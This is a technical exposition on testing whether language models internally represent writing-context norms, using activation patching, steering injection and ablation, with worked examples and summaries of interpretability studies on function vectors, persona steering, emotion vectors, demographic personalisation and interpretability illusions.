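Opiełka and colleagues used mixed-task prompts to see how each vector changed a model's answer. Each prompt had three examples of one relation, two examples of translation from English to French, and a final word with its answer left blank. The models tended to continue translating. The researchers then added a vector for the first relation to the residual stream at the last token and measured which next tokens became more probable. For the word "salty", Llama-3.1-70B without an added vector gave a probability of 49% to the beginning of the French translation and 2% to the antonym "sweet". The table shows the token that gained most from each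 antonym vector.

| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open questions in French | "su", as in "sucré", +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple-choice questions | opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vector from multiple-choice prompts promoted a bracket because the answers in those prompts were letters in brackets. It carried the answer format as well as the relation, and here the format had the stronger effect. The concept vector still promoted the antonym. This example covers one word in one model, at the layers where each vector worked best, but the wider results were similar. Function vectors usually had larger effects when the formats matched, and concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects when the formats differed.

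Concept vectors from English prompts also worked on new content in Spanish. When the mixed-task prompts were in Spanish, the vectors made the model favour Spanish antonyms rather than English ones. The vector supplied the relation without changing the language set by the prompt, which is the kind of result that the proposed test of an arbitrary norm is meant to find. But the models already knew the antonym relation from training, and their prompts already contained examples of it.

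The examples mattered. An earlier study, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), added antonym vectors to prompts without examples. Function vectors produced the right answer about 50% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B and 58% in the 70B model, compared with 14% and 2% for concept vectors. Concept vectors seem able to strengthen a relation already in the prompt, but hardly able to introduce one.

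The 2025 study also found that concept vectors could encode the right relation even when the model answered incorrectly. It found no invariant heads for the relations "previous" and "next", where the best head scored 0.16, compared with 0.75 for the verbal relations. The 70B model was still 98% accurate at naming the previous or next item in familiar lists such as the days of the week. By analogy, a model could write in the right style in every familiar setting without any single state that represents the norm, although the study's search would have missed a nonlinear one.

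Patching within one format could favour heads that are specific to that format. In 2025, adding French and multiple-choice prompts to the search left 89% of the top 100 causal heads unchanged. In 2026, Opiełka and colleagues also copied activations from each format into every other. The five heads with the largest effects always included between one and four of the original causal heads, but none of the five most invariant heads. The result is weak when the activations were copied into multiple-choice prompts, because no head raised the probability of the right answer by more than 0.02.

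Copying one head at a time can also miss heads that only work together, such as two heads that must both signal a story, so the invariant heads may contribute more than these results suggest. Opiełka and colleagues leave open whether the invariant heads detect the relation and pass it to the causal heads or form a separate backup.

For context norms, this means that each candidate set of heads needs separate tests for causal effect and invariance. One set might distinguish papers from stories in every wording and language without influencing the style. Another might control the style but activate differently for medical and legal articles. A researcher who tested the first set for invariance and the second for causal effect could combine the results and report a norm representation, even though neither set contains one.

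If the two sets of heads are separate, path patching can test whether the invariant heads pass information to the causal heads. It copies a head's output into the input of only one later component. The researcher would copy the invariant heads' outputs from a story request into the causal heads' inputs in an article run. If the model then narrates, information about the setting affects the style through the causal heads, and the candidate feature should include both sets.

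## Adding the feature to prompts that lack the cues

Patching copies the whole activation, so a successful patch may have transferred more than the candidate feature. Injection adds only the feature's direction, so it tests whether the feature is enough to produce the style of a setting that isn't mentioned in the prompt.

### The procedure and its controls

The researcher scales the candidate direction to length 1, which gives v, and changes the activation h at a chosen layer to

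h′ = h + αv

The projection on v rises by exactly α. In the earlier three-number example, the story request had a projection of 0.2 and the article request had 5, so an α of 4.8 raises the story request to the article's level. An α of 20 would raise it to 20.2, about four times the article's level, where the model may do things it never does on real text.

It is therefore best to try a range of strengths and compare each with random directions of the same length. Here are some imaginary results for a "research paper" direction added to a request to describe a lighthouse keeper's night:

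| α | Hedges per 1,000 words, candidate | Hedges per 1,000 words, random directions | Coherence with candidate (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 95 |
| 2.5 | 5 | 2 | 94 |
| 5 | 9 | 3 | 90 |
| 10 | 14 | 6 | 40 |

The result at α = 5 is the most useful because the candidate direction adds seven hedges, random directions add one, and the text is still coherent. At α = 10, the model might just be repeating the word "may".

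Random directions are a weak control because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, they are nearly perpendicular to most of the directions the model uses. A direction for another kind of document, such as a legal contract, is a stricter control. It serves the same purpose as the enthusiasm direction proposed earlier for Kialy and colleagues' slang features.

Coherence needs a separate score because standard benchmarks can fail to detect when steering makes a model's text incoherent. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) added directions for six personas, such as "humorous" and "sycophantic", to models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. GPT-4.1-mini scored the responses for the persona and for coherence. Coherence collapsed as the strength rose, and it collapsed at lower strengths when the researchers amplified a persona than when they suppressed one. But scores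 on MMLU changed by at most 0.5% for five of the six personas, even at strengths where the text was already incoherent. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under the unsteered model, did not reliably reveal the collapse either.

The injection site also affects the result. In each of two models, Izawa and colleagues found three attention heads, all in one layer, that contributed most to every persona. They compared injection sites by the highest average persona score each could reach while coherence stayed at 80 or above. For humour in Qwen2.5-7B, the score was 17.8 with injection into the residual stream after the MLP and 60.7 with injection only at the three heads. The heads gave the best result in 20 of 24 comparisons across both models. A failed injection into the residual stream is therefore weak evidence against a feature. However, the persona directions came from system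 prompts that described the persona, so these heads may carry a style instruction unrelated to any setting.

Xu and Sheng (2026), in *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, found directions for eight styles, including "happy", "concise", "French" and "poetic", by comparing activations with and without a prompt that asked for the style. They did not add the direction to activations. Instead, they edited the matrices W through which each layer writes to the residual stream:

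W′ = W + αvvᵀW

This edit multiplies the component of a layer's output along v by 1 + α. If that component is zero, it stays zero, so the method tests the effect of amplifying the direction, not whether the direction is sufficient on its own.

With the best strength α for each style, usually between 1.1 and 1.4, GPT-4 judged 95% of Llama-3-8B's responses to be in the intended style. Their quality score was 7.13 out of 10, compared with 7.89 for the unedited model. With α fixed at 1.0, only 45% were in the intended style and the quality score was 5.23, so a researcher who tried only that strength would have concluded that the directions hardly worked. The paper says the edit produced the style much more consistently than a system prompt did, but in its results the system prompt scored 99%.

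### Features that respond to the prompt and features that change the output

A feature that distinguishes papers from stories may do nothing when a researcher injects it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which respond to patterns in the prompt, from output features, which change what the model writes. They first project each SAE feature's direction on the vocabulary, using the logit lens, and list the 20 tokens it promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature strongly after the words "In my experience," and measure the rise in

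P = (1 − r/|V|)p

Here p is the probability of the highest-ranked token from the list, r is its rank among all possible next tokens, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary.

One feature in layer 8 of a Gemma-2 model was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Amplifying it moderately had no visible effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it by the right amount made the model write about a girl whose hair was a mess. Across 6,800 features in two models, input scores were high mainly in the first half of the layers and output scores in the last third. Features in the layers between tended to score low on both.

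In tests of Gemma-2-9B on a public benchmark, Arad and colleagues improved steering by discarding features with low output scores. This filter raised the benchmark score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20, a factor of 1.9, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31, a factor of 1.2. They report that it made steering two to three times as effective, but the benchmark's original score at layer 20 was 0.191, so part of the gain over that result did not come from the filter.

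*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds, across several tasks and steering methods, that the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour are not the best for steering it. But the output score is not a good filter for context norms. It is high when a feature promotes its own typical words, so a feature that only promotes academic vocabulary would score high. A norm representation might sit in the middle layers and score low on both measures, because later layers still have to turn it into words. A researcher should therefore inject every candidate that passed the earlier tests, whatever its output score.

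### What a successful injection could mean

If the model starts to write like a researcher, the vector may have made it treat the text as a paper, directly caused an academic style, or only raised the probability of some typical academic words. The last effect alone could produce a whole academic passage, because the model tends to continue in the style of the words it has already written.

Projecting the vector on the vocabulary helps to measure the direct effect on words. If u₁ and u₂ are the output vectors of two tokens, the injection directly changes the log-odds between them by about

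α(v·u₁ − v·u₂)

Suppose v·u is 0.3 higher for "suggests" than for "was", and α is 5. The direct effect is then 1.5, which multiplies the odds of "suggests" relative to "was" by about 4.5. If the measured change is 1.6, the later layers contributed almost none of it, but if it is 4, they contributed most of it. The researcher can also subtract αv after the last layer, which removes the direct effect and keeps the later layers' response to the vector.

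Another check is to score something that shares no words with the data used to find the direction. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) provides an example from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. The researchers averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across emotions. The resulting vectors promote emotional words, such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" for the "desperate" vector.

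But the researchers also tested the vectors on choices between activities, where the model answered only with the letter A or B. They added a vector, scaled to half the average length of an activation, at the tokens describing half of the 64 activities, and calculated Elo scores from the model's choices. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had a 50% chance of preferring an activity, the first change would raise that chance to 77% and the second would lower it to 15%. Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with how well each vector's activation without steering had predicted the model's preferences.

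If the vectors only made emotional words more likely in the output, they could not affect a choice between two letters. But inserting the word "blissful" into the description might have had the same effect, so the vectors could still be detecting emotional words. Sofroniew and colleagues addressed this with 12 messages that suggest an emotion without naming it, such as one from a user whose dog has died. The expected vectors activated, but a distributed cue detector could also have responded to words such as "died".

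In a stronger control, a user reports feeling great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol, so the prompts differ by one digit. In the later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the dangerous 8,000 mg dose. A detector that associates large numbers with danger could produce the same result, so this kind of test also needs cases in which the larger number is safer. To test for a context norm, one could tell the model that a magazine prints research in even-numbered issues and fiction in odd-numbered ones, then ask for a piece for issue 8 or issue 9.

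Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, argue that the vectors may be semantic representations of emotion concepts and not functional emotional states. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) adds that steering cannot settle this, because a model also uses semantic features to predict text. Similarly, a "research paper" vector could carry the concept of a paper without making the model write one. Adding the vector might instead produce a story about a lighthouse keeper who writes papers, so the researcher should score subject matter separately from style.

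Cultural context is closer to a setting than emotion is. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) took activations on questions that included a statement such as "I live in Turkey" and subtracted activations on the same kind of questions without the statement. They multiplied the difference by a factor α, from −2 to 2, and added the result to Gemma-2-9B's activations. A vector calculated only from questions about people's names raised the share of culturally appropriate answers about cities from 43% to 67%. On a broader set of cultural questions, the share rose only from 75% to 77%.

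The transfer from names to cities shows that the vector does more than promote the names in its own data, but it may still encode little more than the country's name. In a separate test, putting one local word, such as the name of a dish or currency, before a question sharply narrowed the gap between answers with and without a stated country, so a single word had much of the effect of describing the context.

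### Asking the model what it is writing

A researcher can also inject the vector and ask the model what kind of text the prompt requests. The model should answer "a paper" if the vector represents the setting, but give the correct answer in an academic style if the vector only changes style. It is safer to ask before the model has written anything, because it could otherwise judge from the style of its own text. The model should answer with the letter of an option, and the options should be presented in both orders, in case the vector promotes the word "paper".

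Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used a question in this way to separate a model's judgment of a request from its usual response. They calculated a harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's instruction and a refusal direction at the last token of the whole prompt. Adding either direction to a harmless request could make three chat models refuse it.

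The researchers then appended a question such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to harmless requests, including one about how to "kill the lights". The models normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". The refusal result is weak evidence on its own because "No" was already the normal answer. The harmfulness result is stronger because that direction usually produces refusals, but here it produced agreement, which would be the correct answer if the request were harmful.

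### Papers written in verse

The same logic can be used in a sharper test for settings, which is a proposal and not a published experiment. The researcher tells the model, "In this world, scholars write research papers in verse and letters in prose", asks it for a text about a lighthouse keeper's night without saying what kind, and injects the "paper" feature.

| What the vector carries | Expected output |
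|---|---|
| Academic vocabulary | Academic words, in whatever form the model would have used |
| The setting "research paper" | Verse |
| The usual norm for papers | Academic prose |
| An academic style switch | Academic prose |

If the output is verse, the vector has supplied the setting and the model has applied the rule in the prompt. If the output is academic prose, the vector could carry either a norm or a style switch. To tell which, the researcher could inject the vector into a request for a shopping list, where a style switch should add hedges even though a list has no claims to hedge.

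The word "verse" in the prompt may itself encourage verse, so half of the prompts should reverse the rule: "scholars write letters in verse and research papers in prose". Suppose the model writes verse at these rates:

| Rule | No injection | "Paper" feature | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers in verse, letters in prose | 20% | 70% | 22% |
| Letters in verse, papers in prose | 20% | 10% | 21% |

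Adding the feature changes the rate of verse by +50 points under one rule and −10 under the other, a difference of 60 points. A vector that only made verse more likely would have changed both rates in the same direction. The researcher must also check that the model follows each rule when a prompt explicitly asks for a paper. Verse full of hedges would suggest that the vector represents both the setting and some academic vocabulary, so the researcher needs to score verse and hedging separately.

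Veselovsky and colleagues report a similar result. They averaged the vectors for several cultures and added the average to questions in a language they had left out. In Russian, the share of answers appropriate to Russia rose from 55% to 69%, so the vector seems to have made the model adapt to the local culture, while the prompt determined which culture.

But most questions offered one American answer and one local answer, so the vector might only have steered the model away from the American one. The researchers found a similar improvement when every option came from a different culture. The average vector also raised the share of appropriate answers for the United States from 60% to 66%, which it should not have done if it only steered the model away from American answers.

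### The same direction in a different context

Injection relies on a direction having the same meaning in the prompt that receives it as in the prompts it came from. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that the meaning can change. They found a direction in Gemma-3-27B that separated true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. When a user declared that it was "opposite day" and gave examples, the false answers scored higher along this direction than the true ones. The direction had apparently tracked the answer that the context called for, which is usually the true one.

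The researchers then included opposite-day prompts in the training data to find a more robust direction. Even this direction reversed in two role-played conversations, but only for questions about the conversation's topic. Questions about basic science were largely unaffected. In one conversation, the model's character describes the power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The direction hardly changed after a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. It changed somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model, but much less than in the conversations.

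Lampinen and colleagues also injected a direction calculated just before the model answered. With no earlier conversation, it made the model more likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras, but after the chakra conversation it made "yes" less likely. Its effect was much the same with and without the other conversation, about consciousness. The study covers few conversations, so it does not show how often such reversals happen.

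The rule that papers are in verse could affect a "paper" direction the way opposite day affected the factuality direction. If the direction came only from ordinary prompts, it may track academic style, and injecting it would then produce academic prose even in a model that represents settings. The researcher should calculate the direction from requests for papers and letters under both rules, so that the setting no longer predicts the style. It also seems safer to state the rule as an explicit fiction than to establish it through a long role-play. Before injecting the direction, the researcher should check that it still separates papers from letters in the prompts used for the injection.

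## Removing the feature and seeing what is lost

Ablation tests whether the model needs a feature, while injection tests whether the feature is enough to produce a style. The researcher removes the feature while the model answers a request, then checks which abilities the model has lost.

### Zero, mean and borrowed values

For a direction v of length 1, the simplest ablation subtracts the activation's projection on v:

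h′ = h − (h·v)v

Take two dimensions, with v = (0.6, 0.8) and an article request whose activation is h = (7, 1). The projection is (7 × 0.6) + (1 × 0.8) = 5, so

h′ = (7, 1) − 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4, −3)

The new projection is 0, and the part of the activation at right angles to v stays the same.

The researcher can also set the projection to another value. Suppose the projection is 5 on article requests and 1 on story requests. Mean ablation sets it to the average, 3, which gives (5.8, −0.6). Resample ablation uses the value from another prompt, such as the 1 from a story request, which gives (4.6, −2.2).

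The choice of ablation method can decide the result. If later layers produce academic text whenever the projection exceeds 2.5, the article request still gets academic text after mean ablation, but gets a narrative after the other two methods. Mean ablation also raises the story request's projection from 1 to 3, so the story comes out academic. Measuring the gap in style between article and story requests is therefore safer. In this example, the gap closes under both zero and mean ablation, because zero ablation makes both outputs narrative and mean ablation makes both academic.

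*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a model. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a way to calculate how far from neutral it is. Let a be a request's own projection, b the projection of its partner from the other setting, m their average and c the new value:

dose = 2(m − c) / (b − a)

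The dose is 1 if nothing changes, 0 at the midpoint and −1 if the request takes its partner's value. Setting the article request to zero gives a dose of 2(3 − 0)/(1 − 5) = −1.5, which moves it further towards a story than a real story request is. Setting the story request to zero gives a dose of +1.5, so zero ablation strengthens the story signal by half.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, use the term "spoofing" for this kind of side effect, where the new value inserts false information as well as deleting true information. To reduce it, they replace a component's output with the constant that does the least damage. They tested attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small on sentences that the model had to complete with the right name. For the median component, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much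 as the mean. All four methods delete the same information, so most of the damage from the three usual methods came from spoofing.

The choice between zero and mean ablation matters less when the average projection is close to zero. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) also found no significant difference between the two in an image transformer.

### Which abilities should survive

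If the feature represents the norm, a model without it should stop matching its style to the setting but keep related abilities. The table gives the expected pattern for each hypothesis.

| Test after ablation | Norm representation | Setting representation | Cue detector | Style switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges in plainly worded article requests but not in story requests | Lost | Lost | Kept | Lost |
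| Hedges more in a story when the request has academic wording | May remain | May remain | Lost | Lost |
| Names the setting | Kept | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| Picks academic words out of a list | Kept | Kept | Worse | Kept |
| Hedges when told to | Kept | Kept | Kept | Lost |

The first test needs plainly worded requests for an academic article. Ordinary requests contain academic words that may themselves produce the style, so removing a feature that only detects those words could also make the text less academic.

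Suppose the model normally uses 12 hedges per 1,000 words in articles and 2 in stories, and after ablation it uses 6 in articles and 5 in stories. The gap has shrunk from 10 to 1, a loss of 90%. The loss is selective if the model's other abilities barely change, for example if it still names the setting in 96% of cases, down from 98%, and uses 13 hedges when told to hedge, down from 14.

These tests are not equally difficult, though. Choosing between "story" and "paper" takes one token, while keeping up a style takes hundreds, so mild damage could ruin the style and spare the answer. The researcher should add a writing task that is about as demanding but unrelated to the norm, such as telling the story in the second person. It would also help to find another direction whose removal makes the model misname the setting but still write in the right style, because that would show that naming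 the setting isn't simply harder to damage.

### When nothing is lost

If ablation leaves the style unchanged, the model may still use the feature, because other parts of the network can compensate for its absence. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found such compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts. A later attention layer then contributed more to the answer, and late MLPs that normally reduce the score of the most probable token reduced it less. At middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. If style behaved the same way, removing a feature responsible for ten hedges per 1,000 words would reduce the count by only about three.

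Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect after removing single attention heads in several families of models, though its size varied greatly from token to token. Part of it comes from normalisation, a step that divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so the division amplifies whatever is left. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to a token's score of 15, and removing it makes the normalisation amplify everything by 2%. The score changes by

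(0.02 × 15) − (1.02 × 0.5) = −0.21

More than half of the loss has disappeared, even though no other component now does what the head did. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's contribution on average, but they treat the figure as rough.

Later studies disagree about what the other components do. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes them as dormant backups. When GPT-2 small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three heads help produce "Mary". Removing all three changes the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate.

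Ahmad and colleagues argue that such components are active all along. They varied the strength of the main signal in four models that judged statements true or false, and measured how much each later component contributed to the answer. Of 81 components, 52 were counterweights, which push against the signal in proportion to its strength, so removing the signal also removes the opposition. Lines fitted to the effects at three signal strengths predicted the effects at two strengths in between, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. This is evidence against a backup that switches on only when the signal is nearly gone, at least within the range of normal activations.

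On either account, a small effect doesn't show that the feature is unimportant. The model could also represent the norm in two places, either of which is enough to set the style. To check for both possibilities, a researcher can remove the candidate, then measure how much more each remaining component matters than before. Gong and colleagues ranked heads this way and recovered the eight known backups with an AUROC of 0.94. When they first removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the AUROC averaged 0.40, so the result depended on which heads they removed, not just on the amount of damage.

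Suppose removing the candidate closes 5% of the style gap, removing a second feature closes 10%, and removing both closes 80%. The separate effects add up to 15%, so the other 65 points appear only when neither feature can compensate for the other. The researcher should compare this result with pairs of unrelated features that have similar effects when removed separately.

Ablation can also fail because it removes too little. If researchers remove the feature only at the last token, attention heads can still copy the information from earlier tokens, so they should remove it at every position, including the tokens the model generates. A new probe, trained on the ablated activations, can show whether information about the norm remains. A null result is stronger evidence against the hypothesis if this probe fails, removing the feature together with others also causes no loss, and the same procedure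 does cause a loss for a property the model certainly uses, such as the language of the answer.

### When too much is lost

If ablation does change the style, the cause may be general damage. The usual control is to remove a random direction instead, but this control is often far too mild. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, an activation's projection on a random direction is typically about 1/64 of the activation's length. If its projection on the candidate is a fifth of its length, removing the candidate changes the activation about 13 times as much. A fair control moves the activation equally far along a random direction r of length 1:

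h′ = h − |h·v|r

As with injection, a stricter control is to use a meaningful direction, such as one for the topic of the request, scaled so that removing it causes an equally large change. If removing this direction closes the style gap as much as removing the candidate does, the candidate has no special role. The researcher should also score the text for fluency and relevance, because ablation can put activations outside their normal range.

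### Removing signals linked to demographic cues

In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) tested for selective loss with a different target, the change in a model's film recommendations when a user's messages hint at race, gender or age. GPT-4o wrote conversations for 50 scenarios, each in several versions. In one version, every user message contained a cue, such as a Kwanzaa celebration, the slang phrase "no cap" or a question about playground games. Another version used neutral phrases instead. Both ended with a request for five films.

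Cues associated with Black users and with children changed the recommendations in all five models tested, while cues associated with White users changed them in none. Yan and colleagues subtracted the last token's activation in the neutral conversation from its activation in the cued conversation. The size of this difference correlated with the change in recommendations, and the correlation reached 0.87 for one group in one model.

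They then averaged the differences into one direction each for race, gender and age. In three of the models, they removed one direction at a time from conversations that contained two kinds of cue, using

h′ = h − α(h·v)v

An α of 1 removes the direction exactly. The experiments also used values up to 5, which turns a projection of 5 into −20 and so adds a strong signal in the opposite direction instead of removing the original one.

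GPT-4o labelled each film as either neutral or associated with a group. The share of films associated with the removed dimension fell significantly in 7 of 18 combinations of model, cues and target. In three of those 7, the share for the other dimension did not change. The table shows the changes in percentage points for these three and for one case in which both shares fell.

| Model | Cues | Removed | α | Removed dimension | Other dimension | Removed dimension at α = 1 |
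|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Race and gender | Gender | 5 | −16.9 | +0.4 | −0.9 |
| Mistral-7B | Gender and age | Gender | 5 | −3.9 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | Race and gender | Race | 2 | −3.0 | +0.2 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Race and age | Race | 4 | −13.0 | −10.4 | −5.9 |

The largest selective effect, about 0.85 fewer gender-associated films per list of five, almost disappears with exact removal (α = 1), and none of the three selective cases is significant at that strength. The Qwen result is significant there, and a random direction that changed the activations by the same amount did not reproduce it. This is good evidence that the model used the race direction, but age-associated films also fell at the higher strength, which suggests that the direction was not specific to race.

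Accuracy on MMLU fell by at most 0.6 percentage points at α = 1 and 2.8 at α = 5. This is weak evidence that the model otherwise still worked normally, since Izawa and colleagues found that steering can make a model's text incoherent without lowering its MMLU score much. The overlap between the new and original recommendations is more informative. It was 76% to 89% at α = 1, which removes the feature exactly, but only 39% to 59% at α = 5, so the stronger intervention changed the recommendations much more.

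The cues never named a group, but they still consisted largely of wording and topic. A user who mentions Kwanzaa may get films about Black culture because the model has inferred the user's race, or because those films continue the topic. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate these explanations. They also calculated directions from conversations that stated the user's group outright, and removing those directions changed the recommendations too, usually by less. The directions may therefore capture more than the particular cue phrases, but a stated group could activate the same associated topics. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that different cues for the same group change models' behaviour in different ways, which is hard to explain if the models respond only to the group they infer.

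Nor did Yan and colleagues train a new probe after the ablation, so the demographic information may have survived without affecting the recommendations.

Age-appropriate recommendations for a child can be beneficial, so a cue-conflict version of the removal test could use them as its norm. The conversation would be about playground games, and the user would finish by asking for films either "for my grandson to watch while I sleep" or "for me to watch while my grandson sleeps". A feature that only detects words about childhood should be about equally active in both cases, so removing it should change both lists. If the feature represents the norm that films should suit a child viewer, removing it should make the grandson's list less suitable for a child and leave the grandparent's list mostly unchanged.

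## When an intervention works for the wrong reason

An intervention can change a model's style exactly as predicted without showing how the model normally chooses a style, because the altered activation may trigger a computation that no real prompt triggers. The risk is greatest when a researcher searches for the direction that changes the output most, since that direction may work by triggering such a computation.

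### A dormant pathway in three numbers

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate the problem with a tiny network. It turns a number x into three hidden values, then combines them:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = (0 × h₁) + (2 × h₂) + (1 × h₃) = x

The value h₁ varies with the input but is disconnected, because its weight is 0. The value h₂ could change the output but is dormant, because it is 0 for every input. The network therefore uses only h₃.

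Now take x = 5 as the donor and x = 1 as the recipient, and patch only along v = (0.707, 0.707, 0), a direction that leaves out h₃. The projections are 3.54 for the donor and 0.71 for the recipient, so the patch adds 2.83v, or (2, 2, 0):

(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

The output is (2 × 2) + 1 = 5, the same as the donor's. The patch took the difference between the inputs from h₁ and changed the output through h₂, although the network normally uses neither.

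Matched prompts can create the same situation in a study of norms. Suppose a model chooses its style only by counting academic words, but also represents the setting for other purposes. If two requests differ only in their setting, the count is the same in both and so is dormant for that pair, while the setting varies without affecting the style. Patching along the sum of the count and setting directions would switch the style whenever the setting changed, so a researcher would mistake a cue detector for a representation of the setting. Pairs that differ only in wording can reveal this mistake. Patching along the combined direction would transfer half of the difference in the count and so shift the style, whereas patching along the setting direction alone should leave the style unchanged.

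Makelov and colleagues found a dormant pathway in GPT-2 small when it completed sentences like the earlier one, in which Mary and John go to the store and John gives a drink to Mary. To answer "Mary", the model uses information about whether the repeated name came first or second. Earlier work had traced this information to attention heads and found no significant contribution from the MLP in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended. They applied it to that MLP's hidden values and to the residual stream just after the MLP. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the patch reversed the preference on average.

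| What the patch copied | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the direction's effect depended on its disconnected part, and copying the whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer. Such a part is easy to find because the layer compresses 3,072 hidden values into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on its output. The researchers found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones. They tested the original direction on new names and sentence templates, so overfitting to the training examples does not explain its effect.

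In the residual stream, the "disconnected" part is the part that has no effect on the three attention heads known to use the name's position. Removing it made little difference. All contributions from earlier layers at the last token also pass through the residual stream there, so no earlier signal can bypass the patch.

### A dispute about the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that removing the disconnected part can also make a genuine direction fail. In the tiny network, the genuine direction is h₃, or (0, 0, 1). Its disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), adds nothing to the output because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. The remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the original effect.

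That figure depends on the length of the remainder. By the same calculation, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the genuine one. If the researcher rescales both remainders to length 1, each moves the output all the way to 5, because both point along the only direction that affects the output. The test therefore cannot identify the genuine direction in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial there, since rotating the hidden values would swap the two directions' roles. In GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix values from different parts of the model.

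Wu and colleagues also argue that the search in the MLP found nothing worth explaining, because patching along the direction it found flipped only 4.2% of the answers. They point out that a drop in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the log-odds preference without changing any answer. But GPT-2's preferences were much stronger, typically about 33 to 1 for the right name. Removing 46.7% of that preference leaves odds of about 6.5 to 1, so one component could have a substantial effect and still flip few answers.

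The dispute is mainly about whether to call the result an illusion. Wu and colleagues also conclude that the MLP carries hardly any information about the name's position. A study of norms can avoid this dispute by reporting the effects of both the learned direction and the whole activation, along with the share of answers each one changes.

### Activations outside the normal range

Patching along one direction combines parts of two activations, and the result may be unlike any activation a real prompt produces. Grant, Han and colleagues give a geometric reason to expect this in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (2025). Suppose all normal activations lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the origin. They prove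 that exchanging coordinates will eventually leave any convex region except a box aligned with the axes.

They then examined three intervention methods in language models: adding the difference between two group averages, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, and DAS. With all three, the altered activations were further from the normal ones than normal activations were from each other. They measured the distance between whole sets of activations, so the result does not show what proportion of individual interventions left the normal range.

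An intervention that pushes activations outside their usual range is harmless if later layers ignore the change, or if they respond only to whether a value is positive and the change keeps its sign. It can also be acceptable if the researcher claims only that a direction can control style. The model needs to use its normal path only if the claim is that it normally chooses its style this way.

Grant and colleagues built a small network in which the path matters. Calling its two classes articles and stories, the network computes three units from an activation h, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero:

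unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

It classifies the text as an article if any unit is above zero. The average article activation minus the average story activation is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The last two rows show the result of adding this difference to each story's activation.

| Text | Activation | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Article 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 |
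| Article 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 |
| Story 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |
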